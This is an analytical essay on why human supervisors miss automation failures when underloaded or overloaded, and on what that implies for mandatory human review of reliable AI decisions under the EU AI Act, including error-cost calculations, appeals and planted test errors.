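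Even for planned handovers, a trial would have to separate the effect of extra demand from the effect of warning, since a driver who is suddenly asked about lanes will guess that something is about to happen. One group could get the tasks, another a plain announcement at the same moment, and a third no notice until the handover, with all three facing the same hazard just after taking control. If the announcement worked as well as the tasks, drivers would have needed notice rather than a higher workload. If the tasks worked better, researchers would still have to check whether they had restored capacity or only made drivers look at the right part of the road.

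## Explaining why both idle and busy monitors miss failures

Extra activity has helped some supervisors and harmed others, as we would expect if people can miss a failure in more than one way. Young and Stanton noted in 2002 that explanations of how people perform with automation included effort, trust, workload, vigilance and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). They thought the theory was still unclear. But several of these explanations can be true at once, because they concern different steps between a failure and the response to it.

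### Looking and paying attention

To catch a failure that sets off no alarm, a supervisor usually has to look at the right place while the failure is visible, and then pay enough attention to recognise it:

chance of detection = chance of looking in time × chance of recognising the failure after looking

Other tasks mainly reduce the first number, because people can't look at two displays at once. Monotony mainly reduces the second, because a bored or drowsy person can look straight at a gauge without taking it in. The numbers in this table are an illustration, not data.

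| Supervisor | Looks in time | Recognises the failure after looking | Detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Moderately busy | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Very busy | 45% | 95% | 43% |

Detection is best at a moderate workload, although the supervisor keeps looking less and becoming more attentive as they get busier. An inverted U can therefore appear without a general law linking workload to performance, and without a single mental state that is best at a moderate level.

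The inverted U can also fail to appear. If the idle supervisor recognised 80% of failures instead of 60%, they would detect 76%, more than the moderately busy one, and detection would fall as workload rose. With these numbers, an idle supervisor does worse than a moderately busy one only if they recognise less than about 76% of failures. This could explain why people in the 1993 flight simulation monitored so well when they had no other task. They had more time to look, and watching the moving gauges may have kept their attention high enough.

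Several other results fit this explanation. The students who braked late for a van after half an hour of watching automation probably looked in time, because the van was on the road ahead, but were slow at the next step. Airline pilots who missed altitude calls while talking or operating equipment probably failed at the first step, looking in time. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, general-knowledge questions could raise attention without taking anyone's eyes off the road, but questions about road signs could not.

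However, both looking and noticing can fail at either end of the workload range. When researchers moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, on top of the tracking task, busy people still monitored them poorly. They must often have looked in roughly the right direction without noticing the fault. Idle people also stop looking when they find other things to do, as the drone operators often did in their four-hour sessions. Low demand led them to these other activities, which then kept them from seeing a failure just as a busy person's tasks do.

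How long a failure stays visible also affects whether a monitor misses it. If an idle supervisor recognises a failure on 60% of looks and has time for three independent looks, the chance of missing it every time is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Poor attention would then do little harm in a control room where faults last for minutes, but much more on a road, where there is less time to look. The looks may not be independent, though, since someone who is daydreaming could look three times and take in nothing.

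The equation is also true almost by definition, so its ability to reproduce the inverted U is not evidence for it. It does not specify whether attention falls because capacity shrinks, arousal drops or the mind wanders. It is useful because researchers can measure the first number separately with eye tracking, then calculate the second from the failures that people looked at but did not report.

### Short sessions

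Idle monitors may also do well in experiments because the experiments end too soon to show their performance declining. Parasuraman and colleagues used four 30-minute sessions in their main 1993 study, with breaks between them that may have relieved any monotony. Suppose that idle monitors start by catching 90% of failures and lose 10 percentage points every half hour, while busy ones catch a steady 60%. After half an hour, the idle group is still 20 points ahead. The two groups are level after an hour and a half, and after two hours the idle group is behind. A researcher who ran only half-hour sessions would conclude that less work makes people better monitors, which is true for sessions that short but not for two-hour ones.

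Some evidence suggests that the effects of monotony take tens of minutes to appear. The drone supervisors in Gouraud and colleagues' first experiment began to daydream more with the autopilot only after about 20 minutes, and in one study of automated driving, responses began to deteriorate after 40 minutes. Thackray and Touchstone also found that detection fell during a two-hour radar task, but they attributed the decline to fatigue from visual demand, so it may be unrelated to underload.

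Saying the sessions were too short does not reconcile every underload theory with the flight-simulation results. Young and Stanton found that their measure of attentional capacity fell within the first minute of automated driving. If capacity shrinks that fast and the loss makes people miss failures, the single-task monitors should have shown this effect well within half an hour, but they did not. Either their task was too demanding to shrink capacity, or the loss was too small to matter for watching gauges. Slower processes, such as passive fatigue and mind wandering, are easier to reconcile with the results.

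Busy people also get worse over time. In the 1996 experiment with a single failure, people with three tasks detected it less often late in the session than early, while people who only watched the gauges showed no such decline. The gap between the two groups therefore widened over half an hour. For idle monitors to end up doing worse than busy ones, they would have to start declining later and then decline faster.

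### Frequent failures

Failures were frequent in the 1993 study, and each one that people noticed gave them something to do and reminded them that the automation could go wrong. Idle monitors might therefore do well in the laboratory because they are not idle for long. If the automation failed only once a year, nothing would bring their attention back to it.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it sounds. In the 1996 experiment, people who only watched the gauges kept up their detection for half an hour with just one failure to find, so frequent failures can't be necessary for good monitoring, at least over that period. In the flight simulation, people did about equally well whether automation of constant reliability missed two or seven of every 16 malfunctions. Drone supervisors daydreamed about as much with an error-prone autopilot as with a more reliable one, though the error-prone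 one should have held their attention better if failures kept people engaged.

All of these failure rates are far higher than a mature automated system's, so engagement might depend on the failure rate only when failures are very rare. Engagement may also depend on whether anything happens at all, rather than on failures. A constantly moving gauge gives people something to follow even when the automation works perfectly. A control-room display can look the same for hours, and experiments with moving gauges can't show how that affects the person watching.

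Rare failures also change what people expect, even when they aren't bored. A supervisor who has seen 10,000 correct decisions has good reason to interpret an odd reading as harmless. They may look in time, pay full attention, and still not report the failure, because their response criterion has become stricter. This third way to miss a failure would lower the second number in the equation.

### When it makes sense to look less

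The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers had been too quick to call people complacent. Someone monitoring several displays can't watch them all at once, so it makes sense to look less often at the one that almost never needs attention. Even the best strategy will therefore miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy required. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their objection that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" when the real fault may lie in the design.

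A simple calculation shows what a best strategy might look like. Suppose that each failure stays visible for D seconds, the operator looks every T seconds (where T is at least D), and every look at a failure reveals it. The operator then catches a proportion D/T of failures. If failures occur λ times per second, a missed failure costs M and each look costs k, the average cost per second is

k/T + λM(1 − D/T) = λM + (k − λDM)/T

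Only the last term depends on how often the operator looks. If λDM is greater than k, looking more often always helps, up to once every D seconds. If λDM is less than k, the operator should never look. The quantity λD is roughly the chance that a look will find a failure in progress.

In the flight simulation, a failure lasted ten seconds. Automation that missed two malfunctions in ten minutes was therefore failing for 20 seconds out of 600, so a person would find a failure in one look out of 30. With seven missed malfunctions, it would be about one look in nine. If missing a failure is worse than the effort of 30 looks, the best strategy in both cases is to look every ten seconds. This strategy doesn't explain the puzzling finding that people performed about equally well at the two levels of reliability, because they looked much too rarely to be following it.

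Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) built a more detailed model along these lines in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. It scores how efficiently a person divides attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model too, the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. But these people became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this pattern did not fit complacency, which should have made them less efficient as their trust grew.

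Their conclusion is reasonable but not decisive. People might improve because they trust the automation too much at first and correct this as they notice failures, or because practice makes tracking and fuel management easier, which leaves more time for the gauges. Any judgment about efficiency also depends on the penalties in the model, which may not be the ones that participants cared about. The experimenters had told people in the original studies to concentrate on the manual tasks.

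Real supervisors are far less likely to catch a failure with any one look. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failure lasts ten seconds, only one look in 3.6 million will find it. At one second per look, an operator would have to look for 1,000 hours to catch each failure. That could well be worthwhile if a failure would kill someone. But the operator has to make the effort, and most operators will work for years without benefiting from it.

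Rational sampling explains why busy monitors miss failures better than it explains why idle ones do. A person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by looking, so they should look all the time. To account for idle monitors, the theory has to add that watching is unpleasant or tiring, or that people value their own thoughts more than another look at an unchanging display. The opportunity-cost theory of vigilance makes the second assumption. Rational sampling also can't explain on its own why some people look at a failure without seeing it, because it only covers how people divide their looks.

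### Three models of attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made the best-known attempt to combine these ideas in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They reviewed research on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it against other information. They argued that both result from attention shifting away from the information a person needs to check the automation.

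In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a person's attitudes and the system's apparent reliability create a potential for complacency. Whether this leads to poor monitoring depends on the situation, above all on whether other tasks compete for attention. When poor monitoring has no visible consequences, the person becomes more inclined to rely on the system and monitors it even less. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. Their account also includes people who look at the right information but process it poorly, so it covers both steps in the equation.

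This account fits most of the flight-simulation results. Single-task monitors do well because nothing competes for their attention, and when the automation's reliability varies, the changes remind people to check it. The feedback loop also fits Foroughi and colleagues' finding that trust rose among people who overlooked the automation's errors and fell among those who noticed them. The account explains much less about idle monitors. Students braked late after watching a car drive itself, even though the automation was already off and they had only the road to attend to, so competition between tasks cannot explain the delay.

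Farrell and Lewandowsky, two cognitive psychologists, tried to reproduce such findings in a computer simulation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist model, meaning a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. The model reproduces four findings:

- people monitor worse under automation
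- they do so mainly when its reliability is constant
- the complexity of the task matters
- returning control to the operator from time to time helps

Learning could produce all of this without any fall in arousal or capacity. When people control the gauges by hand, they press a key when a pointer shifts, which strengthens the connection between the two. Under reliable automation, the pointer corrects itself, so people in effect practise doing nothing. They may then fail to act on a fault for the same reason that people stop noticing a neighbour's car alarm. On this view, a spell of manual control would rebuild the connection.

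The simulation shows that learning can explain the findings, but not that it is the correct explanation. Farrell and Lewandowsky already knew the findings when they built the model, and returning control could also help because a period of manual work relieves monotony, raises demand and reminds people how the gauges behave. A learning account would gain more support from a prediction that the other explanations do not share. For example, if practice at not responding impairs monitoring, then an hour with automation that visibly corrects many malfunctions should impair people more than an hour with no malfunctions. Underload theories predict the reverse, because less happens in the second hour.

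Yamani and Horrey (2018), in *A theoretical model of human-automation interaction grounded in resource allocation policy*, applied a similar approach to automated driving. Their model separates drivers' attentional resources (roughly, how much attention they can give) from their allocation policy (roughly, where they direct it). A driver could then miss a hazard because the automation reduced their resources, or because they gave those resources to a phone. Yamani and Horrey meant the model to guide research, and it sorts possible causes better than it predicts how often either will occur.

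### The missing experiment

All these explanations could be partly right, and we can't tell from existing results how much each contributes. A decisive experiment would compare at least three levels of task demand, including one that leaves people with almost nothing to do. Everyone would watch the same display for at least an hour, preferably two, and face the same rare failure, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The failure would occur early for half of each group and late for the other half, to show whether the idle group starts well and then falls behind.

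Detection rates alone could meet the criteria for an inverted U, but the eye recordings would help explain it. If idle people missed failures because they had found something else to do or decided checking was not worth the effort, they would look at the display less often as time passed. A reward for each failure caught would help separate these two causes, since it should change a decision more easily than a habit. If their attention had weakened instead, they would keep looking but fail to recognise what they saw. Researchers would need further tests to tell reduced attentional capacity from daydreaming, such as a clear alarm followed at once by a difficult task, because a daydreamer should recover almost immediately.

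No published experiment seems to have combined these features by December 2026, though several have come close.

| Experiment | Levels of demand | Longest period of supervision | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molloy and Parasuraman | Three | 30 minutes | The simplest task used a different display |
| Saxby and colleagues, second experiment | Three | 30 minutes | The emergency came after the automation was off |
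| Cummings and colleagues | Three, all low | Four hours | No moderately busy or very busy group |
| Foroughi and colleagues, 2023 | One | 40 minutes | No comparison of workloads |

The last of these recorded eye movements and had only two automation errors, so adding two more levels of demand and another hour would bring it close to what is needed.

Nobody has done this, probably in part because it would require so many participants and so much testing time. If the true detection rates were those in the illustration, researchers would need about 156 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 57% and 72%. Three groups would require about 470 people and, with two-hour sessions, 940 hours of testing. Splitting each group between early and late failures would roughly double both figures. Detecting the difference between 72% and 43% would take only about 42 people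 per group. If the illustration is even roughly right, researchers running experiments of the usual size will detect the harm from overwork much more often than the harm from underload, even when both are real.

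## Mandatory human review of highly reliable AI decisions

If people miss failures both when they have too little to do and when they have too much, laws that rely on them to catch AI errors may not work as intended. This concern is strongest for very reliable AI. If a law requires a person to check every decision made by a system that is seldom wrong, the reviewer will see hundreds of good decisions for each bad one. People are poor at detecting rare errors, so the reviewer will probably approve many of the bad decisions. The check then adds little safety, but it looks like a strong safeguard, so the organisation may take fewer other precautions.

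### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

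- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14 calls for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but does not generally require a person to check each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The objection therefore applies to remote biometric identification, and to any organisation that tries to meet the general duty by having someone approve every decision.

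These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

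Article 14 mentions automation bias but not rare errors or long periods with little to do. Awareness of the problem may not be enough, since people in the flight simulations knew that the automation could fail and still missed many failures. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained reviewer, but only an experiment can show how many errors the reviewer catches.

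### Green's critique of oversight policies

The best-known critique of such rules, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get round this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise that staff can override the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

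Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require of them. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

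Green argues that the second flaw follows from the first, because requiring oversight that does not work makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

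Green's evidence supports a broader objection than the one about reliable AI. Many of the algorithms Green discusses make frequent errors, so people can review poorly even when errors are common. The judges often overrode the algorithm, so underload does not explain their mistakes, and giving them more to do would not have corrected them.

Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. For a new system, the agency would probably have to run a trial first, because nobody would have data on how well its reviewers perform. Green does not want governments simply to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

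### Why people miss rare targets

The best evidence about rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Experience does not seem to prevent it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices.

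Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that people's response criterion becomes stricter, while their ability to tell targets from other things does not get much worse. People may also give up searching sooner. A reviewer of reliable AI could similarly become reluctant to object to a bad decision while still being able to recognise it.

This differs from underload, because someone searching one image after another is busy. Visual search also differs from most vigilance tasks, in which the signal soon disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays visible until the expert moves on. Most AI decisions also remain available until the reviewer acts, so reviewing them is closer to baggage screening than to watching a car steer itself.

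Low demand or boredom may still contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Habit may also play a part. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who keep giving the same "no target" response may in some circumstances start giving it too quickly. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" 500 times could do the same, and if so, being able to undo the last click might help.

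The laboratory results may not transfer directly to AI review. The low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis range from 1% to 30%, whereas an AI that makes one error in 1,000 decisions has an error prevalence of 0.1%. The effect could be larger at that rate, but these experiments can't show how large. Reviewers of AI also seldom learn whether they were right to approve a decision, and the effect may depend on such feedback. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, rare hazards had this effect only when people learned whether each answer was right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to put more borderline items in the rare category. Reviewers of AI may therefore miss fewer errors than these experiments suggest, but find fault with more good decisions.

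### When a check does more harm than good

Even a low rate of wrongly overturning good decisions matters when most decisions are good. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the good decisions. The reviewer corrects 50 errors but overturns 999 good decisions, about 20 for each error caught. Review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 1,049.

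Review can still be worthwhile if a missed error is much more harmful than a wrong reversal. Let p be the AI's error rate, h the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of good decisions the reviewer overturns. If a missed error costs M and a wrong reversal costs R, review does more good than harm when

hpM > f(1 − p)R, or M/R > f(1 − p)/(hp)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.999 / (0.5 × 0.001), or about 20. For review to be worthwhile, a missed error must cost more than 20 times as much as a wrong reversal, even before counting the reviewer's pay. The table shows how this threshold changes with the AI's error rate if the reviewer performs equally well at every rate.

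| AI's error rate | Wrong reversals per error caught | Review pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 times a wrong reversal |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 20 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 200 times |

One reply to the objection is that many AI systems are nowhere near this reliable, and the first row shows how much difference that makes. An AI that is very reliable on average can also be unreliable for some groups. If it is wrong about one applicant in 1,000 overall but one in 20 of those with foreign qualifications, reviewing that group's decisions could be worthwhile even if reviewing everyone's is not.

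The harm from mistakes varies just as much. If an AI wrongly cuts off someone's disability benefit, that person may lose their home, whereas wrongly restoring a payment costs the state some money. The first harm could easily be more than 20 times the second. The ratio is probably much lower when an AI sorts customer complaints. An organisation can also reduce the harm from wrong reversals by treating the reviewer's objection as a request for a second look instead of a final decision.

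The calculation also suggests that a stricter criterion is sometimes sensible. A reviewer with the same sensitivity (a d' of 2.33) who overturned only 0.1% of good decisions would catch about 22% of the errors. That is 22 errors and 100 good decisions overturned, or between four and five wrong reversals for each error caught. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong reversal, this reluctant reviewer does more good than harm, but the more critical one does net harm. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the critical reviewer does nearly twice as much good as the reluctant one. An employer who wants reviewers to object more often therefore needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does.

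### People checking the work of AI agents

Few experiments have measured how many AI errors reviewers catch when an AI agent does a whole task by itself. In one, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short pieces of Python code. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed an automatic test for another, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the test for the third. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

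Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Practice may have helped, and so may feedback, because they saw the results of their first three solutions between rounds. In 79% of the tasks they failed, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Skill and time seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each of these groups had only six or seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than others. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair itself, so this does not prove that slower checking catches more errors.

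Seeing an obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success can undo the effect of a failure, a reviewer who sees 999 good decisions in a row is unlikely to stay alert. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the defect. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but it needs replication.

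The experiment had only six tasks, so it cannot show what happens over hundreds of approvals. The closest evidence is from interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". The experiment also doesn't test rare errors, because the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks. Like Green's cases, it shows that people can miss most errors even when errors are common, if the faulty work looks finished.

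In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what the job is like for the reviewer. In four workshops, experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, and were told that university rules required a person to do this. Many checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers used the workshops to explore how to design better tools for reviewers, so the results are little evidence of which approach catches the most errors.

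### Too many approvals to read

The experts in the workshops had less than 15 seconds per answer, so they were overloaded rather than underloaded. Reliable AI can produce either condition, because its error rate doesn't determine how much the reviewer has to read. For example, two people might each review an AI that makes one error in 1,000 decisions. One gets 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds, and about two of them are wrong. The other gets ten decisions a day and sees a wrong one about once every 100 working days. Only the second reviewer could be underloaded.

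Overload is already familiar in computer security. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, about one every 19 seconds, and cannot deal with 67% of them. The teams reported that 83% of alerts were false alarms, so it is reasonable for them to start ignoring some kinds. AI that explains its reasoning step by step could make the overload worse, because each alert would come with an explanation to read.

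A reviewer with 2,000 decisions needs fewer cases or more colleagues, and a secondary task to keep them alert would only take up more of their time. A reviewer with ten decisions has time to investigate each one properly, and may benefit from other work in between. A rule requiring a person to approve everything is likely to give reviewers too many decisions more often than too few, since companies mostly buy AI to make many decisions quickly.

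### Appeals and uncertain cases

Another reply to the objection is that review has purposes besides catching errors. A person can explain a decision, answer for it, and consider circumstances that the system's designers did not foresee. Green accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. But a reviewer with 14 seconds per case can hardly exercise that judgement, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of finding.

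Appeals serve these purposes better, and they also make errors more common among the cases a person sees. Suppose that half of the people whom the AI treats wrongly appeal, along with 1% of everyone else. In the example of 100,000 decisions, the reviewer then gets 1,049 cases, of which 50 are errors, or about one in 21 instead of one in 1,000. A third approach sends reviewers only the decisions the AI is least certain about. The last row of the table assumes that the least certain 2% of decisions contain 60% of the errors. In every row, the reviewer catches half of the errors and overturns 1% of the good decisions they see.

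| What the person reviews | Cases | AI errors among them | Errors caught | Good decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 999 |
| Appeals | 1,049 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Uncertain decisions | 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 19 |

Both alternatives catch fewer errors than full review but overturn far fewer good decisions. Reviewers would also have at least 50 times as long for each case, so they might catch more than half of the errors in the cases they review.

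Each approach misses some errors. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they succeed. Sending reviewers the cases the AI is uncertain about does not catch the errors it makes confidently, which are like the silent defects that passed every test. Conklin and colleagues propose sending reviewers fewer cases when they are busy, but add that this could encourage them to approve whatever they receive. They would record every case the AI handled alone and regularly make people review a sample. They designed this system for submarine crews and have not yet tested it.

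### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Organisations can also make errors seem more common by planting some. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss too many have to take more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a rare letter among similar shapes, and in some sessions the experimenters added trials that always contained a target and gave feedback afterwards. In an experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, the added trials raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked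 sooner at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, but did not search more of the display.

In an experiment with two possible targets, people who only ever saw one of them planted became no better at finding the other. Planted errors may therefore train reviewers to find mistakes the organisation has already thought of, such as a wrong date of birth, but not new kinds of mistakes. The organisation would have to plant a wide range of errors and update them as the AI changes.

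Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Even a small increase in false alarms matters when the AI is reliable. If the share of good decisions that reviewers overturn rose from 1% to 1.5%, they would overturn about 500 more in every 100,000.

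Planting errors would add little work. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions, an organisation would have to add about 52 cases with planted errors to every 1,000 real cases to make one case in 20 an error. Even if planted errors did not improve detection, the organisation could use them to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether oversight is effective. This measurement would overstate detection if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

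### Avoiding partial automation

*To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) proposes a more radical solution, a "cliff-edge" principle. Young explained a year later that designers would skip the stages of automation in which a person does little but must be ready to take over. People would keep doing the job until full automation was possible. Young admits that this is an extreme suggestion and that fully self-driving cars are still a distant goal. Applied to AI decisions, the principle would have people decide cases themselves until the AI no longer needed checking.

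The proposal removes the underloaded supervisor, but it also gives up any benefits of partial automation. The work of Britain's rail signallers suggests that partial automation can succeed when people have enough to do and some time to respond. Green would probably reject the proposal for government algorithms, since Green opposes both leaving decisions to algorithms alone and banning algorithms altogether. Article 14 would also prevent companies from completely removing human oversight of high-risk AI, although checking samples of decisions might be enough in some cases.

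It would also be hard to tell when the AI was ready. An agency could run the AI alongside its staff without acting on the AI's decisions, then investigate every disagreement. If the AI made one error in 1,000 decisions, the agency would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and many more to estimate the rate. Staff would probably make more mistakes than the AI, so most disagreements would come from staff errors. If investigators recognised only half of the AI's errors, its error rate would appear to be half the true rate.
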